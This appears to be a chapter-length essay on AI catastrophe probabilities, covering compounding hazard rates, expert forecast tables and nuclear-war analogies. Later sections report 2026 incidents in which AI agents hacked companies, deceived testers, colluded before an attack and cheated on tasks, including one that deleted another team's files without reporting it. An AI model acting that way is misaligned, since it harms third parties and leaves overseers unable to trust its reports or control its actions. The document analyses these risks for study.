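Because estimates of catastrophic risk are uncertain, Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds but not to base release decisions on them alone. Companies could use them to choose capability thresholds, meaning abilities, such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon, that trigger extra safeguards. Testers can measure an ability more reliably than a probability of disaster. A strict risk limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, which would be easy to defend because of the uncertainty.

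*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers instead consider marginal risk, the extra danger relative to a baseline, and that their baselines differ. If the baseline is whatever competitors have already released, ten companies in turn could each add a little risk and call it negligible, while the total grew to a level none would have accepted at the start.

### When 1% and 20% lead to the same decision

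Both figures support actions that are cheap and would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, such as testing models before release, funding alignment research and preparing for an emergency. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept some of these measures too, since they favour policies that suit a range of estimates.

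Uncertainty about P(doom) hardly affects the case for research, but it could change the decision about a precaution that is expensive or creates dangers of its own. Suppose a long halt in AI development would halve the risk from AI, but would also delay defences against pandemics and other threats, adding 2 percentage points to the risk from those. The halt would increase the total risk by 1.5 points if P(doom) is 1%, and reduce it by 8 points if P(doom) is 20%. It reduces the total risk only if P(doom) is above 4%, which is between the median AI researcher's 5% and the tournament AI experts' 3%.

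International agreements can also depend on estimates of this probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states that have agreed to limit AI but could cheat to win the AI race. Cheating is less tempting if an uncontrolled race is likely to destroy even the winner. When winning is only moderately valuable, the paper treats a P(doom) of 10% without coordination as a reasonable condition for a stable agreement. When winning is worth more, a P(doom) of 33% or higher could offset the stronger temptation. Each state acts on its own estimate, so a published figure could affect whether the agreement lasts even if nobody can show that the figure is right.

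## How a yearly risk adds up over decades

To compare a P(doom) with the safety limits for reactors, people have to convert an estimate for ten or seventy-five years into a yearly figure. People also start from a small yearly risk and conclude that catastrophe is likely within a lifetime and eventually certain. That conclusion depends on how the yearly risk changes later. The common remark that "the risk rises over time" does not settle the question, because it can mean several things.

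Someone who says the risk adds up may mean that cumulative risk grows as the period gets longer. That is true by definition, but people still get it wrong. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues had to discard 555 answers about AI milestones, from 206 respondents, because the probabilities fell as the dates got later.

The speaker may instead mean that the hazard rate rises. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Only evidence can show whether it rises. It does for individual people, since an 80-year-old is more likely to die in the next year than a 30-year-old. The answer is less clear for species. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found roughly constant rates of extinction. It also cites a later study of fossil plankton, in which the chance of extinction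 per million years rose from about 8% for young species to 17% for species 40 million years old. There is no comparable data for superintelligence.

Or the remark may describe people's estimates, which change with the news. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano may think the danger has grown since he published his list in 2023, or that it was always larger than he had realised. Only the first would be a rise in the hazard rate. Estimates can also fall, as AIRO's figure for 2050 did within weeks of its launch.

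An estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date should fall over time even without any news, because fewer years remain. Someone who believes in a steady risk of 1% a year should give catastrophe by 2100 a 52% chance at the end of 2026, 33% at the end of 2060 and 10% at the end of 2090. She would seem increasingly optimistic even though her estimate of the yearly risk hadn't changed.

### From one year to many

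Suppose the hazard rate is *p* every year. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). After *n* years it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that the catastrophe has happened at least once is

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the rate changes from year to year, the same reasoning works with a different *p* in each bracket. The years don't have to be independent, because each year's *p* is the chance of catastrophe given survival up to that point.

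Adding the yearly risks overstates the total risk. A risk of 1% a year for 100 years adds up to 100%, but the formula gives 63.4%, because the risk in year 80 applies only if humanity has survived the first 79 years. Adding is close enough when the total is small. A risk of 0.1% a year for 50 years adds up to 5%, and the correct figure is 4.9%.

A catastrophe can happen at any moment, so statisticians usually work with continuous time. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a paper on predicting falls, defines the hazard rate as the risk per unit of time at a given instant, and stresses that it is a rate and not a probability. To see how the two are related, divide a year with hazard rate *h* into *k* equal slices, each with a risk of *h*/*k*. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − *h*/*k*)^*k*, which approaches e^(−*h*) as the slices get thinner. Over many years the exponents add, which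 gives

cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−*H*)

where *H* is the summed hazard, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. At the rates people usually discuss for AI, the yearly and continuous versions hardly differ. A continuous rate of 1% a year means a 0.995% chance of catastrophe within the year.

The summed hazard *H* can be larger than 1. An *H* of 1 gives a 63% chance of catastrophe, and an *H* of 2 gives 86%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls *H* "cumulative risk", so a cumulative risk of 1 in its model means a 63% chance of catastrophe rather than certainty.

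Hazards from different sources can be added together, unlike probabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a scenario of rapid AI progress with a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a summed hazard of log 4, or about 1.39. Half of that hazard comes from the time spent at each level of capability and half from the steps up to higher levels. If researchers removed either half completely, the summed hazard would fall to log 2. The chance of catastrophe would then be 50% rather than 37.5%, because halving the hazard doesn't halve the probability.

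### When catastrophe becomes certain

If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, the summed hazard grows without limit and the cumulative risk approaches 100%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this constant-rate model to how often AI systems fail at long tasks, and compares it to radioactive decay. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk to humanity would reach 20% after 22 years and 50% after 69 years, which would be humanity's half-life.

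Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the hazard rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state this condition in continuous time, and Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, reaches it by multiplying yearly survival probabilities. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year, to 0.95%, then 0.9025%, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the first year's hazard. Eubanks calls this number the "years at risk", since surviving the entire future is then as hard as surviving 20 years at the starting rate. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

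| Hazard rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | No time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% every year | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 0.1% every year | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1%, falling by a twentieth each year | 7.7% | 16.9% | 18.1% | 18.2% |

Catastrophe can be certain eventually even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. This happens if the risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, because the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. It grows very slowly, though. The cumulative risk is 5% after a century, and it would take roughly 10^30 years to reach 50%. If the yearly risk instead falls with the square of the year, to a quarter of 1% in the second year and a ninth of 1% in the third, the total risk for all time is only 1.6%.

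Eubanks also gives an example where the yearly risk falls fast enough to leave a chance of lasting forever. Someone stores data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, replaces any drive that fails, and adds a copy every year. If the drives fail independently, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever. Any constant yearly chance of an event that destroys all the copies at once, such as a comet impact, reduces this chance to zero.

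While humanity lives on one planet, the yearly risk from natural disasters such as comet impacts adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reasonably leave these disasters out of their model, citing an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even at that upper limit, the cumulative risk would be about 0.01% over a century and would take 600,000 years to reach 50%. A proof that some danger must eventually destroy humanity can therefore be sound without implying a significant risk this century.

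If the yearly rate is constant, permanently reducing it lowers the total risk more the sooner it happens. Suppose the rate is 1% a year and some measure could halve it permanently. Adopting the measure after 10 years would lower the risk over the century from 63% to 42%, while adopting it after 50 years would lower it only to 53%.

### Not knowing the rate

The cases so far assume a known hazard rate, but the rate for AI is unknown. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI poses no existential risk and that it poses a risk of 2% a year indefinitely. Her risk for the first year is 1%, the average of the two. Over a century, her cumulative risk is about 43%, compared with 63% if the rate were known to be 1% a year. The 43% is the average of an 87% chance of catastrophe in the dangerous case and no chance in the safe case. Her cumulative risk can never exceed 50%, because she gives the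 safe case a 50% chance of being true.

Her cumulative risk is lower because each year without a catastrophe makes the safe case more likely. After 50 such years, the probability of the dangerous case has fallen from 50% to 27%, and her yearly risk from 1% to 0.53%. After 100, her yearly risk is 0.23%. *Hazard and Survival* gives the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient's disease is the fast or the slow kind. Each year the patient survives, the estimated risk falls a little, although the disease hasn't changed. According to *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020), the statistician Frank Proschan first described this effect in 1963, for groups that each have a constant rate.

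The 43% is a forecast made in advance by averaging the two cumulative risks, so it doesn't depend on the dispute about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence. That dispute matters only for what a survivor in 2126 should believe.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate makes little difference over short periods. The risk of catastrophe in the first decade is 9.1% if the rate is uncertain and 9.6% if it is known. The gap widens later, so uncertainty weakens the claim that a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly inevitable far more than it weakens a warning about the next ten years.

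### What the dated forecasts imply

Forecasters' probabilities for several dates give some indication of how they expect the hazard rate to change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, the 2026 expert panel, how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. For the scenario of rapid AI progress, the median expert gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

On these figures, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 99% through 2030 and 95% through 2050. If we get through 2030, the chance of surviving the next twenty years is therefore 95/99, or 96%, which is a hazard rate of 0.21% a year. The chance of surviving the fifty years after that is 90/95, or 94.7%, which is a hazard rate of 0.11% a year.

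The table applies the same method to other forecasts. AIRO's figures and the panel's figures with no scenario specified come from the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO, the dashboard of forecasts by AI models. The 2022 tournament figures come from an account that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The rates up to 2030 cover the period from the date of each forecast to the end of 2030.

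| Forecast of a global catastrophe from AI | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| AIRO at launch | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
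| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35%, 5%, 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

In every row except the first, the rate is highest between 2031 and 2050, as one would expect from people who think the dangerous systems don't exist yet. Nuclear weapons already exist, and the tournament's superforecasters gave figures for a nuclear catastrophe that imply a fairly steady rate of 0.06% a year to 2030, 0.07% to 2050 and 0.04% after that. In AIRO's forecasts, the AI rate rises even within this decade. The models gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the first twelve months, but their figure for 2030 implies about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period.

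After 2050, the yearly rate falls in every row. If the rapid scenario's yearly rate of 0.21% had continued, the risk by 2100 would be 14% instead of 10%. AIRO's would be 18.5% instead of 12.3%.

The panel's numbers could mean that forecasters expect the danger to pass its peak by mid-century, or that they are uncertain about a constant rate. Some may expect a peak, and in the panel's written comments a few expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a very large one. But uncertainty alone could produce the same numbers. For example, a forecaster might give an 87% chance that AI poses no danger on this scale and a 13% chance that it poses a permanent danger of 2% a year. Her cumulative risk is 1.1% by 2030, 5.1% by 2050 and 10.1% by 2100, almost exactly the panel's medians for rapid progress. She doesn't expect the danger to subside, but if nothing has happened by 2050,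 she will conclude that it probably never existed.

This explanation can't account for the rise before 2050 in the other rows, because a mixture of constant rates always gives a falling rate. Those forecasters must expect the danger itself to grow at first.

Small changes in the implied rates may also mean nothing. The 2022 superforecasters estimated the risk of a global catastrophe with no human cause, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.0026% by 2030, 0.015% by 2050 and 0.05% by 2100. Those figures imply that the yearly rate doubles after 2030, but there is no apparent reason for asteroid impacts to become twice as common. The superforecasters probably chose each number because it looked reasonable on its own. Since they could double a rate by accident, the halving in the panel's rapid scenario is weak evidence of what its experts expect.

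AIRO offers a partial check, because its models also forecast global catastrophes from any cause, at 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. Subtracting the summed hazard from AI leaves about 0.10% a year for all other causes, both before and after 2050. So only the implied rate from AI falls after 2050, by half.

### Medians and extinction

The derived rates describe a group's medians, and possibly no one in the group. Suppose three experts give these probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100:

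| Expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The medians match the panel's rapid scenario and imply a rate of 0.11% a year after 2050. Expert A's rate for that period is 0.43%, about ten times her rate for the previous two decades. B's is 0.02% and C's is 0.04%, both much lower than their rates for those decades. The medians don't show that A expects the danger to grow while B and C expect it to fade. The institute could avoid this problem by calculating each expert's rates first and publishing the median of those.

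The risk of extinction may also change over time differently from the risk of global catastrophe. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The yearly risk implied by these forecasts keeps rising, from 0.0015% between 2031 and 2050 to 0.007% afterwards, and more than nine-tenths of the risk for the century comes after 2050. The AI experts gave 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, which imply that the yearly risk falls from 0.05% to 0.04% between the same two periods.

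In a survey after the tournament, the institute also asked about the risk of extinction by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts' was 6% and 7%. Two-thirds of the superforecasters' risk up to 2200 therefore fell after 2100, compared with a seventh of the experts'. The question didn't specify AI as the cause, so part of the later risk may come from something else. Still, the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also put most of their risk after 2100, which suggests that people with a low P(doom) for this century often expect the danger to develop more slowly than others do.

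In the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5% both for the next 100 years and with no time limit. This is puzzling because a constant rate that produces 5% in one century would produce 40% in ten centuries and approach certainty after that. Taken at face value, the medians imply that nearly all the danger comes in the first hundred years. The means were also close, which suggests the same.

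That reading probably assumes more careful thought than the respondents gave the question. Many of them may have written 5% because it is a small round number, and a person asked about "future AI advances" may not be thinking beyond a century. But the matching medians show that the typical respondent did not compound a constant yearly risk, because with no time limit that would have given an answer close to 100%.

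### From 10% in a decade to 65% in a century

Evan Hubinger put the risk over the next decade at "more than 10%". If each of the ten decades in a century carries a 10% risk, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the cumulative risk is about 65%. This assumes the rate persists for ninety years beyond the decade his estimate covered. All the cases below start with a 10% risk in the first decade.

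| What happens to the danger | Risk over 50 years | Risk over 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ends after the first decade | 10% | 10% |
| The hazard rate halves each decade | 18.5% | 19% |
| It is constant, with an even chance of 0% or 20% a decade | 34% | 45% |
| It is constant at 10% a decade | 41% | 65% |
| The hazard rate doubles each decade | 96% | Over 99.9% |

*Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a one-off danger as a single drop in the probability of survival. The danger in the top row, for example, multiplies the chance of being alive at every later date by 0.9. Whether the drop comes in 2030 or 2035 makes no difference to the chance of surviving until 2126, as long as the danger afterwards is the same. A persistent danger keeps lowering the chance of survival, so its effect depends mostly on how long people are exposed to it.

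The third row shows how much the 65% depends on knowing the rate. Someone who gives 10% because they are unsure whether the danger is real should expect a cumulative risk of 45% over the century, even if the danger, if real, never declines.

All five cases give the first decade the same risk, so we can't use that decade to tell which row is right. Hubinger's statement covers only the first decade. Turning his 10% into 65% over a century requires assuming that people who survive the first decade will face the same risk in each of the next nine, which he did not claim.

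## The argument that the danger from AI keeps recurring

People who expect AI to pose the same danger decade after decade often draw on the history of nuclear weapons. According to a comparison widely attributed to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, you can expect a man to walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. His chance of falling grows with the time he spends on the rope, even if the rope gets no more dangerous.

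Russell also predicted, in *The Future of Mankind* (1950), that unless something unforeseeable happened, the twentieth century would bring human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, as UnHerd (2021) pointed out.

The novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow set a shorter deadline in his 1960 speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would go off "through accident, or folly, or madness". He expected China and several other countries to have stocks of bombs within six years, and some of the bombs to explode within ten. He called this a certainty, but only if the powers failed to agree on stopping nuclear tests and the arms race sped up and spread. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes him as calling nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", which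 omits his condition and replaces his prediction that some bombs would explode with a prediction of war.

Snow's forecast can be checked against history only in part. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned all but underground nuclear tests in 1963. China tested a bomb the next year, but most of the other states that could have built one did not.

### Martin Hellman's yearly estimates

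Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped invent public-key cryptography, has spent decades trying to turn such warnings into a rate. In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s, he imagines a man who fires a revolver at his own head once a day. If the gun has 600 chambers and one bullet, he has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. More chambers would delay his death but not prevent it. Hellman thought that every false alert, small war and equipment failure carried a small chance of starting a nuclear war, and that over a century these chances made one "virtually inevitable".

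His later work estimated the risk numerically. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes one calculation, which covers only crises over Cuba. He counted three events that could have started such a crisis, a rate of about 6% a year. He gave each a 33% chance of becoming a major crisis, and each major crisis a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% to 1% chance of nuclear use a year.

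Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, replaced this chain with a simpler argument about full-scale nuclear war. A risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of avoiding such a war for sixty years. A risk of 0.1% a year seemed too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before one. He therefore settled on 1% a year, by which he meant anything from 0.3% to 3%.

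The case that 0.1% a year is too low is the weaker half of the argument. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, supports it by assuming that a crisis as severe as that of 1962 happens about once every sixty years, each with more than a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war. But a 10% chance every sixty years is only 0.17% a year. The annual risk gets near 1% only if lesser crises add a great deal, or if the chance of war in 1962 was closer to the "one out of three and even" that President Kennedy reportedly gave, which works out at 0.6% to 0.8% a year. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, or 0.02% a year, which is lower than Kennedy's estimate by a factor of up to fifty.

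American destroyers forced three Soviet submarines to the surface, and the Americans learned only forty years later that the submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes. Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, concluded in retirement that Khrushchev and Kennedy had been "lucky as well as wise" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012).

### What sixty years without a nuclear war are worth as evidence

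The table shows the chance of going sixty years without a war at several constant yearly risks. The 0.38% figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* and covers only those two countries.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 60 years without a war | Risk over a century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 16% | 95% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
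| 0.38% | 80% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% |

Sixty years without nuclear war nearly rule out an annual risk of 10%, and they favour 0.1% over 3% by about 6 to 1. They favour 0.1% over 1% by only 1.7 to 1, although those two rates imply very different risks over a century. The period is too short to establish either that deterrence works or that we have merely been lucky. Observation selection distorts this evidence less than it distorts the record on extinction, since even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors to observe it.

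Near misses provide less reassurance than one might hope. In *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"*, Perkins (2014) reviews the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American weapons accidents. Between 1950 and 1968 there were at least 1,200 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons. In 1961, for example, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina, and a single remaining safety mechanism stopped one of its bombs from exploding. None of the 1,200 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that record is statistically compatible with a chance of up to 0.25% per accident. With more than sixty accidents a year, a 0.25% chance per accident would have meant about a 15% yearly chance of an accidental explosion.

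### The same argument about AI

Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. Many actors will build dangerous systems and run them again and again.
2. Each exposure carries a chance of catastrophe, and this chance does not shrink towards zero.
3. The exposures are independent enough for their risks to add up.
4. No later state of the world ends them.

If all four are true, catastrophe is eventually close to certain, though the argument doesn't establish when it would happen. Only the simplest form of the argument, which compounds a single measured failure rate, has to assume that the risks in different years are independent. If each year's risk already accounts for what happened in earlier years, the formula for cumulative risk holds without that assumption.

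Roman Yampolskiy, whose P(doom) is above 99%, makes the most demanding version of the argument. He thinks nobody can fully explain, predict or verify a system much smarter than its makers. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion. He argues that developers may succeed with the next few models, but the systems keep learning, changing themselves and meeting hostile people. A safety check on today's version may therefore not hold for tomorrow's, and a single sufficiently bad decision could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

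In his example, a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about three billion billion decisions in total. If the decisions were independent, each would need to have less than about a 1 in 300 billion billion chance of causing a catastrophe to keep the total risk below 1%.

Engineers do build things with failure chances this small. Someone who guessed at a random 128-bit encryption key that many times would have only about a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of finding it. A risk can therefore be above zero without ever adding up to much. But the example also supports Yampolskiy's argument, because people who break encryption rarely guess the key. They find a flaw in the method, which can expose every key at once, and nobody can yet show that a trained AI system has no comparable flaw.

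### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom attributes the recurring danger to technology in general rather than to AI systems. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon in a kitchen from common materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that in advance.

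AI could itself be a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it, or it could speed up the invention of other technologies that might be black balls. If each major invention had a 0.1% chance of being one, a hundred inventions would carry a total risk of 9.5%, whether they took a century or AI systems doing research produced them in ten years. At the faster pace, the yearly risk would be about ten times as high, and people would have far less time to prepare for each invention.

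Unlike Hellman's revolver, which certainly holds a bullet, the urn may contain no black balls, so the cumulative risk can't exceed the probability that it contains at least one. Bostrom also thinks disaster is extremely likely only while the world lacks both strong global governance and a reliable way to stop individuals from doing enormous harm.

### Exposure in the incidents of 2026

The premise about repeated exposure has the best evidence, at least for today's systems. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this attack and earlier news that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments.

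The British government's AI Security Institute then found similar behaviour in its own evaluations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from the same two companies had attacked "real people and organizations". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) added that the agents had used deception.

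These were tests, which people run partly to find out whether a system is safe to use. If a far more capable system behaved the same way, the test itself could expose people to the danger. A company would then add to the risk with every model it tested, including those it decided not to release.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. This count can't be turned into a rate, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or published, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

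The incidents show that several developers run systems that sometimes go beyond the limits set for them, and that this can happen more than once within months. None of the incidents came close to an existential catastrophe, and the systems involved probably could not have caused one. Whether people will run superintelligent systems as freely depends on cost, law and what the first such system does.

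### A cheating rate of 0.8%

A small chance of failure adds up quickly over many runs. The security company Gray Swan publishes a record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task. Faisal (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in December 2026, at 0.8%. At that rate, the chance of at least one cheat passes 50% after 87 independent runs and reaches 99.97% after a thousand.

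But the 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios. If the model cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24, the average would still be 0.8%. A company that used the model equally often in all 25 would almost certainly see it cheat within a thousand runs, but a company that used it in only one, picked at random, would have a 96% chance of never seeing it cheat. The two companies could reasonably disagree about how reliable the model is.

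A cheat is also very far from a catastrophe. Faisal describes a test in which an agent was asked to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using and finished without reporting it. At a rate of 0.8%, a billion runs would produce eight million cheats of some kind. If one cheat in a trillion led to catastrophe, the total risk would be about 1 in 125,000. If one in ten million did, it would be 55%. The estimate therefore depends on how often a cheat leads to catastrophe, which Gray Swan's tests can't measure.

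### Learning from accidents

The risk per exposure may fall over time, as it has in aviation, where investigators study crashes and flying has become much safer as a result. The American air force learned more slowly from its accidents with nuclear weapons. According to Perkins, its bombers began flying continuous patrols with hydrogen bombs in 1958, and a study that year suggested that about twelve would crash annually. The air force continued the patrols after the accident over North Carolina and another over Spain in 1966, and ended them only after a third crash, in Greenland in 1968. It was able to learn so slowly because none of the accidents set off a nuclear explosion.

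The physicist Richard Garwin, quoted in The Strategist, calculated the effect of steadily reducing the risk of nuclear war. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total for all time is only about 5%. But if the improvement stops after ten years, the yearly risk stays at about 0.1%, and the total reaches 13% over a century and keeps growing.

The total risk from AI depends on the number of exposures as well as the risk of each. If there are a billion runs a year, each with a 1 in a trillion chance of catastrophe, the yearly risk is 0.1%. If the next year brings ten billion runs, each with one-fifth the risk, the yearly risk doubles to 0.2%. The total danger can therefore grow even while developers truthfully report that every model is safer than the last.

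Progress at the best companies may not spread to the others. Faisal reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. If people used GPT-6.2 Astra for 90% of their tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash for the rest, the models would cheat on about 7% of tasks overall, and Gemini would account for about 90% of the cheating. When a single careless user can cause the danger, the least careful developer may matter more than the average one.

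These figures support one part of the optimists' case, because such a large gap suggests that training can change how often a model cheats. But they can't show that training would work on a system clever enough to recognise every test.

### Shared causes of failure

The Strategist rejects the comparison between nuclear risk and repeated coip flips because human decisions are "more like loaded dice", where one throw changes the odds on the next. The high risk of nuclear war in 1962 made war less likely in 1963. A frightening accident with AI could also lower the later risk, or it could raise it if one government responded by racing to build a system before its rivals did.

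Hellman agrees that the risk varies greatly over time, but replies that nobody can tell when the next crisis will come, so a constant rate is a reasonable way to describe the future and perhaps the only possible one. This works if crises come and go around a stable average, but not if the average is drifting, and the war in Ukraine led him to raise his own estimate. He had compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver once every fifteen years. He now thought the world was playing once for every year the war continued. Even that estimate is hard to refute quickly, because at a one-in-six risk per year, there is still a 58% chance that three years would pass without disaster.

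Failures of AI systems can also share a cause, because thousands of copies of a model have the same training and the same flaws. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Each time, people had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Because the incidents had these circumstances in common, they should not be counted as four independent failures of judgement.

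Whether a shared cause raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how many systems must fail to produce one. Suppose a million copies of a model each have a one in a million chance of turning dangerous this year. If they fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, but practically no chance that a hundred do. If they can fail only through a single shared flaw, the chance that any fails is one in a million, but all of them would fail together. Independent failures are therefore more dangerous if a single rogue copy is enough for a catastrophe, while a shared flaw is more dangerous if it takes many copies or if people rely on some copies to watch the others.

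The attack on Hugging Face suggests that cooperation between agents can link failures, as a common design can. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack. Any formula that treats each run as independent fits cooperating agents poorly.

### Ways the exposure could end

The people who argue that disaster is inevitable mostly want to persuade others to prevent it, so they also propose ways to avoid it. Hellman thinks the nuclear danger will end only if nations give up war as a way of thinking. Freezing or halving nuclear arsenals would not be enough, he argues, and even if nations abolished them, people would still know how to rebuild them. Bostrom proposes much stronger policing and global governance. Yampolskiy proposes building narrower systems instead of general superintelligence.

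All three therefore make a conditional claim, as Snow did, that if people stay on the present course, the risk adds up until something happens. The arithmetic of repeated risk can't show how likely people are to leave that course. A fair estimate of cumulative risk has to include some chance of each way of leaving it, so a person can accept Yampolskiy's reasoning about permanent exposure and still estimate a risk far below 99%.

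A way out of the recurring danger has to last. A ban on superintelligence that failed after forty years would only postpone the danger. Nuclear abolition is fragile because people would still know how to build the weapons, and the same problem would make a ban on superintelligence harder to keep as computing became cheaper. A well-behaved superintelligence would not necessarily end the danger either. It might make a mistake in designing a successor, or meet a situation so unfamiliar that it behaved in a new way. Anyone who thinks the danger is over once the first such system proves safe has to explain why neither would happen.

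### Harms that build on one another

All the arguments so far treat catastrophe as a single event that either happens or doesn't on each occasion. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), calls this the decisive picture and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis. On her account, AI could cause many harms that are serious but not existential, such as mass manipulation, insecure infrastructure, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms weaken the institutions that normally repair such damage, until a shock that a healthy society would survive causes an irreversible collapse.

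In Kasirzadeh's scenario, every harm changes the odds for the next, whereas a revolver is just as dangerous after a thousand harmless pulls of the trigger as it was before them. In a simple model, the yearly chance of collapse starts at 0.01% and doubles with each unrepaired harm, and one such harm happens every year. The cumulative risk is then 10% after ten years and 93% after fourteen. If people repair each harm before the next arrives, the yearly chance never rises, and the risk over a century is 1%.

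If the yearly risk is constant but unknown, each year without a catastrophe is a small reason to think that it is low. Such a year is less reassuring if harms are accumulating, because it may only bring society closer to the threshold. Whether institutions recover from each shock as fully and quickly as they did from the one before would then be more useful evidence.

The weakness of the hypothesis is that it doesn't specify where the threshold is. Societies have survived world wars, plagues and financial crashes that did more damage than any harm from AI so far, and they often built stronger institutions in response. A country can also lose trust in its news and elections for decades without causing an existential catastrophe. That would require damage that spreads nearly everywhere and leaves no region able to rebuild. AI might make this more likely than earlier technologies did, because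 the same few systems are used all over the world, but Kasirzadeh describes a plausible path without estimating its probability.

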